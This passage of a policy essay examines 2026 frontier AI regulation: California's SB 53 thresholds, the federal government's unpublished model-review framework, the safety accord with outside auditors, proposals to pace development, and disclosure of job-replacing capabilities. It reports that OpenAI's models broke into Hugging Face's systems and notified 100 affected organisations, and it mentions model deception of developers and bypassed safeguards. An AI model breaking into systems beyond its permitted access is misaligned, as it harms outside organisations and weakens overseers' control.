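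The law faced a more serious test in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). To count as an incident, an event normally has to involve death or injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which means more than $1 billion in damage if nobody is hurt. The only exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

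The legislature specifically had cyberattacks by AI models in mind, yet the first prominent case was too small to report. Adding economic harms to such a law could repeat this flaw. A threshold of 100,000 lost jobs, for example, would be met only after the damage was done.

The public learned the extent of the problem from OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September the company had sent notices to 100 outside organisations affected by misbehaving models. Around the same time, the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California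 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). No court seems to have imposed a fine under SB 53 by early December.

The case also exposed a limit of the whistleblower rules. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact for METR and another evaluator in a review of the attack. OpenAI said the employees had broken its policies. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among those recipients.

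Politicians and companies now want stronger rules. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. These reports will provide the first official statistics, though the initial one may cover very few incidents because the threshold is high.

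### Should these laws cover jobs?

There are good reasons to limit frontier AI laws to physical and security harms. Almost everyone agrees that a biological attack is bad, but people disagree about whether automating payroll work is bad. Employers save money, prices may fall, and some clerks will find better work. A law that put this kind of automation in the same category as weapons would also draw opposition from every industry that hopes to buy the technology. Even without that opposition, SB 53 had to be narrowed considerably before it could pass.

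The structure of these laws also suits disasters. A developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests its models against that threshold and applies safeguards. If a model can help make a nerve agent, the safeguard is to make the model refuse such requests. Protecting clerks' jobs in the same way would mean making models refuse to do payroll, which hardly anyone wants. The Office of Emergency Services also has no particular expertise in retraining workers.

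These are strong arguments against adding job loss to the definition of catastrophic risk. They are much weaker against a separate requirement that developers disclose economic information, because a company could report what its model can do without having to prevent anyone from using it.

The best argument for such a duty is that California has already accepted its reasoning. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a response to the "evidence dilemma" over when to act. Companies hold the evidence, so the state makes them share it and gives officials a way to check it. A labour ministry faces the same dilemma. (Several of the report's writers and advisers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.)

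This would also add little work, because large developers already report every quarter on internal models. They could add a page listing the occupations whose main tasks their best internal model can do, and send it to California's Employment Development Department. From January the department will also receive the state's new layoff notices, so it could compare what models can do with the layoffs employers report.

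In the insurance example, a quarterly report would arrive up to three months after the developer discovered that its model could settle disputed claims. The government would start preparing between months 0 and 3 and have support ready between months 22 and 25. At worst, 1,000 people would lose their jobs before support was ready, compared with 4,000 if preparation started at release. For a model with an internal lead of 15 weeks, like Claude Mythos Preview, the state would have 2 to 15 weeks' notice before general release.

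A duty to report which jobs a model can do would need to include a duty to test for this. SB 53 requires companies to summarise any assessment they have made, which works for catastrophic risk because the law also requires them to explain how they assess it. No law requires a developer to test whether its model can do a clerk's job. If companies had to report such results but didn't have to test, they could avoid reporting by never testing. Requiring them to test their models on a standard set of tasks from the largest occupations would solve this and make the results comparable between companies.

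Officials would also have to inform the clerks, and the colleges that train them, without revealing each developer's plans to its rivals. The department could name an occupation publicly once two developers had reported it, without identifying the developers. But when one developer was well ahead, this rule would delay the news when it was most valuable, so the department would also need a time limit, such as six months, after which it would publish even a single developer's report in the same anonymous form.

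### Objections to state rules

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of having a national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones". An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act.

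Congress may do so. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create federal rules and block state laws specifically about AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it. (The administration also has voluntary arrangements with developers for testing models before release.)

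Companies have made a similar complaint about a patchwork of rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly follow fifty safety regimes, so the complaint has some merit. But it is a weak objection to the existing laws, because New York changed its act to resemble California's, and the guide by Maheshwari and colleagues shows that a single report on internal use can satisfy both states and the European Code. SB 53 also lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the state finds the federal standard at least equivalent.

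The complaint would be stronger against economic reporting rules. States already disagree about how large a part AI must play before a layoff counts as caused by AI, and developers could face the same confusion if each state chose its own list of occupations and its own tests. A national duty would be better, since a model that can replace clerks in one state can replace them in others. But if a federal law blocked state rules without creating its own economic duty, no one could require developers to report this information. The draft's wording suggests that California could keep its layoff notices, which regulate employers, but might lose the power to require developers to disclose what their next model can do.

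Without waiting for Congress, California legislators introduced bills in December on AI that improves itself, protections for workers' data and independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that they also want to review SB 53, less than a year after it took effect. A review would be a natural time to add a quarterly page on occupations, which would not require changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

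## The US government's private arrangements with AI companies

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union let developers report many things in confidence, but the laws themselves are public. In 2026 the US federal government began reviewing unreleased models under rules it has not published. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto AI model licensing system". He asks, among other things, which models the rules cover, who has seen them, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. In December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

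Arrangements like these can leave the public, Congress and the agencies responsible for employment uninformed about what the companies are building, even if some officials know.

### From a voluntary order to a withdrawn model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to produce a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The test would set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order barred using these provisions to create a mandatory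 licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new act of Congress.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

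Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards, not a formal test with an agreed threshold. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. But a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them and, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as an export. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the bureau rescinded it in May 2025.

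OpenAI came next. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, instead of to everyone as planned. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the case that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day. Later that month, Google said it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

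The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. There are only two cases, and no law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products and had good reason to treat the request as an order. An ordinary licence has published criteria and usually a right of appeal, whereas the June order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

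The lesson for employers was that a model could disappear without notice. An insurer that had moved its claims work to Fable 5 would have lost access to it for 19 days. This risk might make firms slower to adopt new models, which would give workers more time to adjust, but nobody could base plans on that delay.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework on time and went through it with company staff on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

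Some of the government's private arrangements with AI companies have leaked. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), the administration's framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It requires detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering including them.

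Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. This suits a security test, because an early version may behave differently from the final one, but officials then see the model near the end of its internal lead. In the insurance example, a review 30 days before release would start in month 5. If the security officials told a labour ministry that same day, support would be ready in month 27, after 3,000 people had lost their jobs. If preparation began at release, 4,000 people would lose their jobs before support was ready. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before selected partners got it, so a 30-day review could have begun in the second week.

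While officials were gaining access, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing body in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without outside oversight. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

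The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The attached index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page framework itself, another is a draft executive order, and the other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was approving customers before it had settled the rules.

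The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security and the privacy of internal deliberations. Secrecy is easy to justify for the hacking test, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. It is harder to justify for the whole seven-page document, which officials had already discussed with company staff, unless everyone in those discussions had a security clearance. The claim about deliberations also looks weak, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the exemption for deliberations generally protects advice given before a decision, not the rules an agency then applies. No court seems to have ruled on the government's reasons yet.

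### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the accord is only "morally binding" but leaves open the possibility of legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

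The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's did in July.

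These deadlines do not set a date for the auditors to finish their work or require anyone to publish the findings. A listed company has to publish its financial auditor's opinion with its accounts, but an AI auditor's report could go only to the board, so even the government might not see it.

Each company will also hire its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully,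 and the factories polluted less.

AI safety is harder to measure than smokestack emissions, so auditors would have more room to favor their clients, and repeat measurements would be less conclusive. The task force could still copy the other two parts of the experiment by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all six companies contribute to.

### Does anyone collect information on employment?

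| Arrangement | Who receives information | Subject | Information on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | Mainly security officials | Hacking ability and national security | None known |
| Approval of trusted partners | Office of the National Cyber Director | Which customers get a model early | Indirect |
| September accord | The company's board and auditor | Model safety | None in the published deadlines |
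| Task force's report | The White House | Risks and opportunities of AI | Possible |

The June order does not mention the Labor Department, and its only provision on jobs is for recruiting federal cybersecurity specialists. Its threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that could run a claims department but was bad at hacking would not be covered. The most capable models tend to be good at both, but the officials reviewing them have no instruction to check for office skills.

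The lists of trusted partners come closest to economic information. The government told Protect Democracy that it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A labour ministry that saw three large insurers on such a list would know they were likely to be among the first employers to use the model, and could ask them about their plans. But the order created this early access to improve cybersecurity, so an insurer on the list might use the model only for security and not in its claims department. Nothing suggests that the National Cyber Director shares the lists with the Labor Department.

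The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the period began when Trump announced the task force on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The report could cover jobs, but neither official is responsible for employment.

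Some in Congress have given the subject more attention. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office dated the same day as the executive order, has sections on labour-market data, AI questions in federal surveys, disclosures in layoff notices and forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI. It also provides for voluntary reporting by companies on AI use.

### Proposals to pace development

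Some employees of AI companies want the government to do more than examine finished models. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is itself a small disclosure, since many people who work close to unreleased models evidently think the government may need to slow AI development. It doesn't show what any particular signatory has seen.

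Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he outlined legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

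The wait is aimed at AI research acceleration and would lengthen the time between models. By itself, it would help workers less than one might expect. Suppose it delays the claims model in the insurance example by three months. The release and the first dismissals would both come three months later, but a government that waits for the release would also start preparing three months later, so support would still be four months late. The extra time helps only if the government is already preparing or if someone tells it about the model during the wait.

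Evaluators inside the companies could do that. When METR studied Anthropic's pace of research, it could publish only what the company allowed. A law could instead require evaluators to report to officials, including the Labor Department, even without the company's consent. None of Amodei's five measures is specifically about jobs, though a required risk assessment could cover employment.

### Regulatory capture

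David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a measure that costs it money if the measure costs its rivals more. Anthropic's support for a rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule is in the public interest, even if Anthropic would have to pay for it.

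| Amodei's measure | Who would bear most of the burden | Support for Sacks's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developers that do not yet write them, especially small ones | Strong if small companies have to comply |
| Outside testing | The same companies | Strong if small companies have to comply |
| Evaluators inside companies | Large developers that have not yet let evaluators in | Moderate, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have |
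| Power to block training | Normally the developers with the strongest models | Depends on how impartial the officials are |
| Wait before using a stronger model | Developers whose new models speed up research most | Weak, if followers can catch up without waiting |

The first three measures would cost large companies little more than small ones. If they cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while a developer with $200 million in annual revenue would spend 10%. A size threshold would remove most of this burden on small developers. If the law applied only above $500 million in revenue, as most of California's duties do, the smaller developer would pay nothing and no company would pay more than 4% of its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*,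 argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

A threshold does not protect Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has let METR inspect its records, so a law would raise its costs less than those of a large developer that does neither. Sacks has a point here, although Anthropic could simply want its rivals to take the same precautions.

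The wait, by contrast, sets a developer back by the length of the wait multiplied by the increase in pace that its new model would bring, measured in days of normal progress. To use invented numbers, if the leader's new model would raise its pace from 1.5 times normal to 2 times, a 90-day wait would set it back 90 × 0.5 = 45 days. If a follower's new model would raise its pace from 1.1 times normal to 1.2 times, the same wait would set it back 9 days. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so Anthropic would probably lose more from this rule than most of its rivals.

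The law's definition of "much stronger" could reverse this result. If it means stronger than the company's own last model, a follower that catches up in one jump has to wait even though the leader has used an equally good model for months, so the rule would protect the leader. If it means stronger than any model already in use, the follower doesn't have to wait. But the regulator would have to know the best internal model at every company to apply that definition, so a fair pacing rule depends on good disclosure.

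Sacks's charge applies at least as well to the administration's own arrangement. The rules came out of private talks with large companies, and only the participants can read them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI labs are unhappy about this. A startup that cannot find out the threshold cannot prepare to cross it, and its customers may be unable to get on the list of trusted partners.

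In June, however, the government acted against one of the largest companies, which does not look like ordinary capture. Favouritism may be a greater danger. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while approving the model of a competitor his family has invested in. Secret rules would make such favouritism hard for outsiders to detect.

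### Confidential oversight or publication

Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps details of a model's hacking abilities from attackers. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive details about models could become a target once they are concentrated in federal systems.

Because these arrangements are private, outsiders have to trust the officials as well as the company. They cannot check whether the tests were any good, whether the government treated companies equally, or whether anyone noticed that a model could do the work of a large occupation. Earlier agreements that gave the government access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI also made no provision for public transparency.

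The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, is an example of partial disclosure. It keeps companies' filings confidential, but its rules are public. It reports to Congress every year and publishes a version of the report with the number of cases and their outcomes. The labor secretary is a non-voting member, although the role is narrow and mainly concerns compliance with employment law.

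The AI framework could work much the same way. The White House could publish the seven pages with the security thresholds blacked out, report how many models it reviewed and how many it delayed, and give the rest to a congressional committee. A Labor Department official with a seat in the reviews would need to know only which kinds of office work a model does much better than models already on sale, and when the developer plans to release it. The official would not need to see the model's code or know how the developer trained it.

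Congress could also make the reviews compulsory. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's hacking test is already a foundation for a mandatory system. Senator Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The information would still go to an intelligence agency with no responsibility for jobs.
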